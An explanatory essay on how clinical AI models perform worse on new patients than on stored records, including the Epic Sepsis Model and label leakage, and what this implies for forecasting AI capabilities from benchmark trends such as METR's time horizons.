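# What the gap between retrospective and prospective results in clinical AI teaches about forecasting AI capabilities

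## Background: how medical AI is tested and how AI progress is forecast

Clinical AI models use data such as scans, blood tests or electronic health records to estimate something about a patient. One might mark a possible tumour on a mammogram, and another might predict how likely a ward patient is to deteriorate overnight. Developers nearly always test these models first on existing hospital records, which cost little and already include the outcomes. The results often change when the same models later run on new patients. Some models have done far worse than they did on the stored records, others have done about as well, and a few have done better in trials.

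Medicine has measured the gap between retrospective and prospective results more carefully than any other field that uses AI. Its findings are relevant to forecasting AI capabilities in general, because forecasters mostly work from scores on standard tests and must also judge how far a good score carries over into use.

A retrospective evaluation tests a model on data that already existed when the test was designed. A prospective evaluation freezes the model, then runs it on cases that arrive later, using only the data available at that moment. The performance gap is a model's retrospective score minus its prospective score on the same measure, so it is negative when the model does better prospectively.

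### What the scores measure

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients on its wards, 50 of whom will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold the hospital chose.

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

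Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of well patients that it doesn't flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. A nurse who gets an alert needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, to judge how likely it is to be right. Here the PPV is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about 70% of alerts are false alarms even though sensitivity and specificity are both fairly high.

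PPV depends on how common the condition is, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the developers had tested this model on stored records chosen so that half the patients had sepsis, which is convenient when cases are rare. Among 1,000 such records, it would flag 400 patients with sepsis and 50 without, for a PPV of 89%. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, it would flag 8 who develop it and 99 who don't, for a PPV of about 7%. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI, gives an intermediate example in which 200 people in 1,000 are sick and a test with 80% sensitivity and 87.5% specificity has a PPV of 61.5%.

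All three numbers also depend on the threshold. If the hospital lowers it so that the model catches 45 of the 50 sepsis patients, false alarms might double to 190, and PPV would fall to 19%. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the AUC or c statistic) doesn't depend on a threshold because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. Pairing each of the 50 patients who will develop sepsis with each of the 950 who will not gives 47,500 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the sick patient has the higher score, so an AUROC of 0.90 means that 42,750 pairs are in the right order. Random ranking would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

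The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is convenient for comparing models, and much of the medical literature reports it. But it also doesn't show how many alerts a ward will receive. The European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics warns in *ESR Essentials* that a change in AUROC has little direct clinical meaning. Nor does the AUROC measure calibration, which is whether patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill about 20% of the time. When a model does poorly on new data, its calibration is more likely to have worsened than its ranking of patients by risk, according to Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*.

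### From stored records to routine use

Lists of the stages of testing differ in detail. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, has six: internal validation, external validation, the silent run, the randomised trial and routine use, plus a small pilot of how clinicians use the tool.

Internal validation means testing a model on patients from the same source as the training data. It is meant to detect overfitting, where a model has fitted quirks of its training records that other patients do not share. Collins and colleagues showed how much a model's performance can be overstated without it. They took the records of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom had died within 28 days, and built many models from samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients. Ten of the fourteen predictors were random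 noise. A model built on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. Models built on small samples and tested on the same patients they were trained on had AUROCs from 0.7 to just under 1. With very large samples, the overstatement almost disappeared.

Internal validation cannot detect quirks shared by all the data from one source, such as a hospital's scanner or coding practices. Splitting the records at random does not help, and Collins and colleagues object to the habit of calling the two halves independent.

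External validation tests a model at a different hospital or on a different population. The drop in performance can be small. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes a model for detecting kidney disease from heart tracings that had an AUROC of 0.885 on held-back patients and 0.861 at an outside community hospital. In the same review, a model for judging lung nodules scored from 0.712 to 0.918 across three outside sites, so a single outside test could have made it look either mediocre or excellent. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) cites models of antipsychotic treatment for schizophrenia that predicted well where researchers had built them but close to chance elsewhere. Collins and colleagues conclude that variation between places and periods is normal, and that nobody can prove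 a model valid everywhere.

External validation is usually still retrospective. The outside hospital's records are complete by the time anyone tests the model on them, with late blood results back and diagnoses entered. In a silent run, by contrast, the model makes predictions in real time in the hospital where it is meant to work, but clinicians don't see them, so care goes on as before. Missing data, delays and changed file formats show up at this stage.

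Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model for predicting obstruction in infants with swollen kidneys. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, when they ran it silently. They traced the drop to differences in the mix of ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format, problems that testing on stored records had not revealed. After they addressed these, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

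*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 silent trials that met its criteria among 891 articles, and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most of the 75 reported measures such as AUROC and PPV, but far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians on site had established. Even a good silent trial can't show directly that a tool saves pathologists time or changes their decisions, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, because nobody has acted on the output.

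The earlier stages all measure a model's predictions, while a randomised trial measures what happens when people use them. Researchers randomly assign which patients or wards get the model, so if the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the cause. The trial can measure the field outcome, the result people care about in real use, such as deaths or cancers found. An AUROC is only a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in that is quicker or cheaper to obtain.

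A model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how much it helps patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* gives several reasons why an accurate, externally validated model may not help them: its predictions may arrive too late, repeat what clinicians already know, or bury them in alerts. A model that ranks patients only slightly better may still be worth having if the improvement is near the point where doctors would change the treatment. One weakness of trials is that they often take several years, by which time the developers may have replaced the model, as Fosset and colleagues note.

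Testing should continue in routine use, the last stage, because patients and medical practice keep changing. Fosset and colleagues distinguish monitoring a model's scores from monitoring patients' outcomes, and neither can replace the other. A model may rank patients as well as before while its benefit fades because staff have stopped responding to alerts. Its score can also fall while it is helping patients. If an alert prompts early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record will show a false alarm. A silent run gives a cleaner measure of the performance gap, since no one has acted on the predictions.

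Many products skip stages of testing. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only 3 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (HealthDay, 2026). The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning tool, was already running in hundreds of US hospitals when a large independent evaluation found that it performed poorly.

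### Benchmarks and the time horizon

Outside medicine, researchers usually test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or automatic checks, and compare the models' scores. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real problems from open-source software projects, limited to those that were well specified and whose solutions a program could check.

Benchmark scores are hard to use in forecasts. A rise from 60% to 80% has no natural unit, and the score stops being informative once models approach 100%, which now happens quickly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a unit that avoids both problems, the time horizon. Most of them worked at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%,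 where length is the time a human expert takes.

To compute it, they first paid skilled people to do the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. They then ran each model about eight times on each task, marked every run a success or a failure, and fitted a curve:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted probability of success is σ(0), or one half.

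Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that a model works unattended for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The hours are also based on how long a newcomer would take. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

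### The two inferences in a forecast

A benchmark trend forecast extends the past growth of benchmark scores and reads a real-world ability off the extended line. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, stood at 110 minutes. They chose one working month, 167 hours, as the level at which AI might transform the economy or become dangerous. Getting from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings, or 3.7 years, which points to the end of 2028. Their own central estimate was mid-2029, a little later because o3 sat above the fitted line. (METR has since warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.)

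Kwa and colleagues say this forecast holds "if the trend continues and observed performance trends generalize to real-world tasks". The first condition is needed to predict future scores from past ones, and it could fail if, for example, growth in computing power slows or AI begins to speed up AI research. The second is needed to predict real-world performance from scores. Someone could correctly predict the month a model reaches 167 hours and still be wrong about what that model does in a company. The published interval, about two years wide around mid-2029, doesn't account for either condition failing, although they attribute most of their uncertainty to whether these conditions hold.

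Medical evidence is relevant to the second inference. Clinical researchers have often scored the same model on stored records and then in use, a comparison that forecasters need but seldom have. They rarely follow a long series of improving models, so their work is little help in judging whether a trend will last.

Kwa and colleagues ran a limited test of the second inference by rating their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the work is going on. Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. This gives some reassurance about how fast models are improving on messy work, but less about how well they do it at any given time. All the tasks were also ones that a program could mark.

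A benchmark resembles a retrospective study mainly in that the cases are fixed, someone already knows the answers, and the inputs are complete. METR's tasks come with everything needed to do them, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge of a project, much as a ward doctor works while many test results are still outstanding. Benchmarks also have a counterpart to overfitting. METR (2026) observed that developers can train models on anything a computer can grade, which makes it hard to build a gradable task that doesn't overstate what models can do. Task selection may have the opposite effect, because benchmark makers tend to pick tasks that current models fail. The gap between benchmark and field performance could then be smaller than the medical comparison suggests, or models could even do better in the field.

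The parallel is loose in other respects too. A sepsis model answers one question with one number, and it can't ask for a missing blood test. A general model produces free text that may differ each time it is given the same question, and it can, at least in principle, ask for the test. Fosset and colleagues consider their methods for predictive models necessary but not sufficient for language models. A hospital may also run one classifier for years, whereas a forecaster has to consider a series of models, and the gap between retrospective and prospective results could change from one model to the next.

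A clinical trial tests a model together with the staff and hospital around it, while a time horizon describes a model working alone. A trial may find no benefit because nurses ignored good alerts, which matters a great deal to the hospital but less to someone forecasting what next year's models will be able to do.

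## Systematic reviews of medical imaging and prediction studies

Systematic reviews supply most of the evidence on how researchers test clinical AI. Reviewers search medical databases with fixed terms, keep every study that meets criteria they set in advance, and extract the same facts from each one. Some then pool the results into a single estimate, called a meta-analysis. Reviews are better at showing how often researchers use a particular study design than how accurate the models are, because pooling flawed studies produces an estimate that looks precise but keeps their flaws.

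### What the reviews counted

Four reviews from 2019 to 2021 cover the first wave of deep learning in medicine, when developers began training large neural networks directly on images. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu and colleagues, 2019) and *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that compared such models with clinicians. In 2021, Wu, Wu and colleagues analysed the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, and they summarised the analysis in *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (2022). Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed models that diagnose COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans.

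| Review | Period | Included | Main count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2012 to June 2019 | 82 studies | 25 tested the model on outside data |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 2010 to June 2019 | 81 non-randomised studies | 9 were prospective |
| Wu and colleagues | January 2015 to December 2020 | 130 devices | 126 had only retrospective tests |
| Roberts and colleagues | January to October 2020 | 62 studies | No model was fit for clinical use |

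Liu and colleagues found that the models performed about as well as the professionals, with pooled sensitivity of 87.0% against 86.4% and pooled specificity of 92.5% against 90.5%. But that comparison uses only 14 of the 82 studies, because the others did not test both on the same outside sample. Where a study reported several results, the reviewers used the most accurate. Across the 69 studies with enough data to calculate these measures, the models' sensitivity ranged from 9.7% to 100%.

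Nagendran and colleagues reviewed both the methods and the claims of 81 studies. Nine were prospective, six of them run in a working clinic, and the reviewers rated 58 of the 81 at high risk of bias. In 61 abstracts, AI was described as at least comparable with clinicians, although the median comparison group contained only four experts. None of the 23 abstracts that called AI superior said that prospective trials were still needed. Seven papers suggested that doctors could start using the algorithm now, but only two of them had tested it prospectively in real conditions.

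The device records contained even less evidence. None of the 54 devices that Wu and colleagues classed as high-risk had a prospective study. Companies reported testing at more than one site for 37 of the 130 devices, and eight of those 37 used just two sites. The public summaries gave no sample size for 59 devices, and the median among the rest was 300. These counts cover only what companies disclosed, so some may have done more testing.

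Roberts and colleagues started from 2,212 papers and dropped most of the eligible ones for poor documentation, so the 62 that remained were the better-documented part of the field. They still judged none of the models usable. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* lists their reasons, including too little validation and datasets that were too small or too mixed.

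Most of these models are now obsolete, but more recent reviews give similar counts. Of the 47 studies of type 2 diabetes in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, 11 tested the model on an independent group of patients. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* covers 13 studies of three-dimensional mammography published between 2017 and 2025, and 12 of them were retrospective. In *Artificial intelligence for women’s reproductive health*, 11% of the endometriosis studies, 10% of the polycystic ovary syndrome studies and none of the infertility studies included outside testing.

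The broadest of the new reviews has a sampling problem. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, searched for papers from January 2017 to April 2026, found 43,394 records and charted 275. They report that prospective and external validation were both uncommon. But they chose the 275 with a scoring rule that favoured, among other things, any mention of a prospective or randomised evaluation, and that set aside papers whose main strength was testing at more hospitals. The rule may partly explain the shortage of external validation. The shortage of prospective validation is harder to explain this way, because the rule favoured papers that mentioned it.

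### How far scores fall on outside data

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, measured how much image-reading models' scores drop on outside data. They searched PubMed, the main database of medical papers, for studies published between 1 January 2015 and 1 April 2021 that tested such a model on outside data. They found 83 studies with 86 algorithms, and compared each algorithm's score on internal data with its score on outside data.

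A fall of at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, counted as modest, and a fall of at least 0.10 as substantial. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data, 42 (49%) had at least a modest fall and 21 (24%) had a substantial one. *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes the measure as AUROC. It also gives the shares of algorithms that did better, which completes the distribution.

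| Change in score on outside data | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Fell by less than 0.05 | 28 | 33% |
| Stayed the same or rose by less than 0.05 | 12 | 14% |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 | 3% |
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 | 1% |

So the median loss in AUROC was under 0.05. That is a bigger loss than it sounds, since a model whose AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.85 puts 15% of pairs of patients in the wrong order instead of 10%. Someone who knew only the internal score would have been a little too optimistic about the typical algorithm and badly wrong about one algorithm in four.

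Chance alone can't explain why 70 of the 86 scores fell on outside datasets. Those datasets were significantly smaller than the ones the developers had used, so scores on them would vary more, but chance should raise scores about as often as it lowers them.

Yu and colleagues found that none of the study characteristics they recorded predicted which algorithms would perform worse in external validation. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* notes that these characteristics included the size of the development dataset and the number of institutions that supplied it, even though earlier research had found that bigger datasets help. The review's 86 algorithms covered different body parts, diseases and measures, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it would be rash to conclude from it that more data doesn't help.

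The algorithms in the review were also not a random sample. Seong Ho Park of the University of Ulsan and colleagues had found that only 6% of radiology AI studies reported any test on external data, according to AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation*. Teams that run such tests are probably more careful than average. Yu and colleagues also list publication bias as a possible problem, and a team whose model did much worse at another hospital may well not have published the result. Both effects would make the published drops in performance smaller than the typical drop.

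*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a separate review of 535 deep learning papers from 2015 to 2019, reports a similar figure. Of the papers, 98% were retrospective, and 77 allowed a direct comparison. In those 77, performance fell by 6% on average, with individual results ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%.

Wu and colleagues trained three versions of a model to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays, each on data from a different US hospital, and tested every version at all three. The version trained on Stanford patients was almost 10% less accurate at the other two hospitals, according to *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The gap between groups of patients also widened, which a single average would have hidden. At Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the locally trained version had an AUROC 0.024 lower for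 Black patients than for white patients, while the differences for the two versions trained elsewhere were 0.043 and 0.109.

Some kinds of model seem to perform better than others on new data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* compares internal and external scores. A brain-scan model had an accuracy of 96.4% on its original data and 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India, and a brain-wave model fell only from 92.5% to 90.2%. But a voice model fell from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.78, and a model of movement and handwriting fell from about 82% balanced accuracy to between 38% and 65% on languages left out of its training. The list is short, but it makes sense that models of speech or writing would lose the most performance when the language or recording conditions change.

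### Where the extra accuracy comes from

**Selected cases.** Sick patients are scarce in most hospitals, so researchers often assemble test sets by hand. In the studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed, the median test set had 337 cases, and 44% of them were positive, a much higher share than in almost any clinic. As in the sepsis example, PPV falls when the condition is rarer. A model with Liu and colleagues' pooled figures would have a PPV of 90% on such a test set, but about 10% if one patient in a hundred were ill. *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) gathered the bias ratings that earlier reviewers had given to 423 studies. Patient selection was rated worst, with 243 studies (57%) at high or unclear risk of bias.

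**Disease spectrum.** Sensitivity usually changes when the patients change, although the arithmetic above assumes it doesn't. Large tumours are easier to find than small ones. Suppose a model finds 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones. On a test set where 80% of the tumours are large, its sensitivity is 88%. In a screening programme where only 30% are large, its sensitivity falls to about 70%, even though it is just as good at finding tumours of each size.

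The effect can also inflate scores on outside tests. The largest rise in Yu and colleagues' review came from a public collection of breast ultrasound images whose creators said it contained very straightforward examples. A good external score is therefore weak evidence if nobody knows how the outside hospital chose its cases.

Leakage between training and test data can inflate a model's score. If images of the same patient appear in both sets, the model can score well by recognising the patient. Leakage is subtler when developers keep adjusting a model until it does well on the test set, because they are then using that set as training data. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of ultrasound AI for gynaecological cancers in which 95% of the studies were at significant risk of bias. Many lacked a proper split between training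 and test data, and only five had any external validation.

One classifier for photographs of the cervix had near-perfect accuracy on stored images, but researchers later traced that score to overfitting, which looks like skill on the original data. The usual gap in this area is much smaller. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.93 in 15 studies with internal tests and 0.90 in 8 studies with external ones, while sensitivity fell from 89% to 83% and specificity barely changed. The two groups contain different studies, so this is only a rough guide to how much performance one model would lose. Still, the comparison suggests that a near-perfect score should prompt a search for data leakage.

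Differences between scanners or sites can confound a model's results. Suppose hospital A, which scans mostly very ill people, contributes 1,000 chest X-rays, 300 of them showing pneumonia, and hospital B contributes 1,000 with only 10 cases. A model cannot detect pneumonia but can tell the hospitals apart, perhaps from a marker in the corner of the film, and it gives every image from A the higher score. Counting ties as half, its AUROC on the pooled images is 0.78. At a third hospital, its AUROC would be 0.5.

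A random split would not expose the trick here either, since both halves contain both hospitals. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* reports that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed a similar problem in COVID-19 detectors, which relied on confounding factors and failed in new hospitals. In AuntMinnie's *How well does imaging AI perform in the real world?*, the researcher Eric Oermann reports a significant loss of performance at only three of five test sites.

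Selective reporting can inflate published accuracy. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 85%, and tests them all on the same 337 images. Chance would typically move each result up or down by about two percentage points. If the versions erred independently, the best of the 20 would score about 88% or 89%, and the team would publish that one. In practice the versions tend to fail on the same images, so the inflation would be smaller. Readers can seldom check for this, because only 4 of the 81 studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed had public data and only 6 had public code.

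These causes overlap, and no review has measured how much each contributes to the drop in performance. Case selection and disease spectrum partly reflect an unrepresentative test, and a hospital can correct for them if it knows its own patients. Leakage and confounding are worse, because the model never had the ability the test appeared to show.

### From outside data to live use

Only three of the studies that Yu and colleagues reviewed had collected any data prospectively. Their 81% figure therefore measures what happens when a model is applied to records from elsewhere, and does not cover live use.

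Systematic reviews have found very few prospective studies of clinical AI. Macheka, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways*, searched for prospective studies of AI in cancer care after diagnosis, published between January 2013 and May 2023. They started with 12,457 publications and kept 15.

One of the 15 includes a rare comparison of software's results in simulation and in real treatment. Canadian researchers had software plan radiotherapy for men with prostate cancer, and clinicians chose between its plans and human ones. The clinicians chose the software's plans 92% of the time in simulation, but 71% of the time when the choice decided a real patient's treatment. The software's plans had scored better than the human ones on quantitative measures, so a test of plan quality alone would have missed the drop.

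Nagendran and colleagues describe another comparison, from one of only two published randomised trials of deep learning in imaging that they found. An AI platform for diagnosing cataracts in children was 98% accurate in an earlier clinical test but 87% accurate in the trial. The accuracy of its treatment recommendations fell from 93% to 71%. Senior consultants in the trial were 99% accurate on diagnosis and 97% on treatment. The earlier test was also done in a clinical setting, though without randomisation, so results from one live setting may not carry over to another.

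Retrospective and prospective studies sometimes give similar results. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* pools studies of AI that detects macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. Sensitivity was 91% in ten retrospective studies and 89% in four prospective ones, and specificity was 91% and 97%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the data don't rule out a sizeable drop in sensitivity, because the combined figure for the four prospective studies could plausibly lie anywhere from 72% to 96%. The two groups also contain different models, so the comparison can't show how much any one model's performance differs between the two kinds of study.

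It is even harder to learn from these reviews whether patients benefit, because a review can't extract outcomes that the original researchers never recorded. Xu and colleagues found any measure of workflow or process in just 13 of their 275 records, and those measures are only a step towards patients' health.

Most reviews also treat each model as a separate case, which makes them less useful for studying trends. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* is an exception. It covers models that predict whether treatment before surgery will clear the tumour. From 2019 to 2026, their AUROC rose slightly in internal tests but declined gradually on outside data. Someone extrapolating from the internal tests would have wrongly predicted improvement on outside data. However, there were only 16 external results, from different models tested on different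 patients, so the decline may reflect harder tests or chance.

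## Outside validation: the Epic sepsis models

Unlike most of the models in those reviews, the Epic Sepsis Model has a record that covers its developer's claims, outside tests, and its replacement. Epic Systems includes the model with its electronic health record software, which it sells to more than half of US hospitals. Researchers have tested the model's two versions on more than a million hospital visits. The AUROCs range from slightly below chance to above 0.9, and much of that spread comes from decisions about which scores to count and how to define sepsis.

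### Version 1 and the Michigan test

Version 1 is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. Epic built the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes during the patient's stay and alerts staff when the score reaches the hospital's threshold.

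Epic's internal documents and data it had reported with outside researchers gave its sepsis model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. By 2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the first independent test. They used scores the software had calculated during 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of these. The software's AUROC was 0.63.

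Michigan used a threshold of 6, which is within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold the model alerted in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Sepsis occurred in 843 of the flagged hospitalisations, a PPV of 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reported that on a stricter test, which counts only sepsis that develops within four hours of an alert, staff would make 109 assessments per case if they reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold.

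A warning is most useful when doctors have not yet acted. Of the patients the model missed, 60% still received antibiotics in time, meaning before sepsis set in or within three hours afterward. The model flagged 183 patients who did not get antibiotics in time. These figures imply that roughly 870 patients were treated late and that the model flagged about a fifth of them, or one for every 38 alerts.

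### What counted as sepsis

No single test confirms sepsis, so anyone evaluating a sepsis model must first choose a rule for deciding who had it and when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, blamed this choice for most of the discrepancy. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that billing habits differ between hospitals and that clinicians miss cases. A model trained on this definition learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

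The Michigan team instead used criteria close to those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. They also counted only scores from before sepsis began. Singh nonetheless said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides defined sepsis differently.

Earlier results from Colorado show how much the definition of sepsis can matter. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, tested version 1 at five hospitals, using billing codes to identify sepsis. They found it in 18% of hospitalisations, more than twice the Michigan rate, and the model had an AUROC of 0.73 and a PPV of 44%. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a sepsis rate of 7%, its PPV would have been about 21%. So most of the difference between Colorado's 44% and Michigan's 12% comes from how many patients each team counted as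 having sepsis. Colorado's higher rate may partly reflect sicker patients, since the test covered only 15 wards, four of them intensive care units.

Epic's public reply was mostly about the threshold. The company told Fierce Healthcare that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to "cast a wide net", and that attending doctors and nurses should use a higher one. It also said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the model could have helped the same 183 late-treated patients.

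The threshold affects the number of false alarms but not the AUROC, so it can't explain the fall from 0.76 or more to 0.63. Michigan's threshold missed 67% of cases, and a higher one would have missed more and given later warnings. In a study of thresholds from 8 to 10 that TechTarget reported, clinicians had already acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score got that high. In *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review asked Epic about a study of higher thresholds, and Epic agreed that they bring later alerts. Whatever threshold they set, hospitals using version 1 therefore had to choose between many false alarms and warnings that came too late.

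The argument about local testing is stronger. In Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of the company's clinicians wrote that predictive models need analysis and tuning in each setting, and that Epic provides a tool for hospitals to check the model on their own patients. This is sensible advice, but it means the published range of 0.76 to 0.83 was a poor guide for a hospital that had not done this check.

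### Why the same model does better at some hospitals

A later study compared how version 1 performed at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

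A higher rate of sepsis doesn't by itself change the AUROC, as it does PPV. The researchers suggested that sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people. A racing heart and low blood pressure distinguish a patient with sepsis from one with a broken wrist, but are much less useful for distinguishing sepsis from heart failure. Michigan Medicine is a large academic hospital that takes complicated cases, so its AUROC of 0.63 was probably lower than a small community hospital would have found.

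A model's performance can also change over time at the same hospital. When COVID-19 arrived, version 1 alerts rose sharply at 24 hospitals, even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

### Label leakage

The Michigan result did not explain why the model had looked good in other tests. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, suspected that the model was picking up on what doctors were already doing. They collected version 1's scores from 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each hospitalisation, they used the highest score the model had produced before a cut-off time. They then moved the cut-off earlier and recalculated the results.

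| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, when the record was full of evidence of it and nobody needed a warning. Counting only the scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, as the 2021 study did, gave almost the same AUROC as in that study.

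For the 0.47, Kamran and colleagues used only predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria or a clinician first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, whichever came earlier. The signs they counted were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood), or a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The PPV in this analysis was 5%, about the same as the share of all hospitalisations with sepsis, so a patient who triggered an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as one picked at random.

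Press reports, such as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, often gave the final figure as 53%. That number comes from the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), and it excludes only the scores recorded after blood cultures. But the first sign that clinicians had begun to act was a lactate test in 47.1% of sepsis hospitalisations and blood cultures in only 20.0%, so the 53% still includes many scores from after that point.

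Kamran and colleagues call the underlying problem label leakage, which happens when a model's inputs contain information that exists only because someone already suspected or knew the answer. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, and doctors prescribe antibiotics when they think a patient may have an infection.

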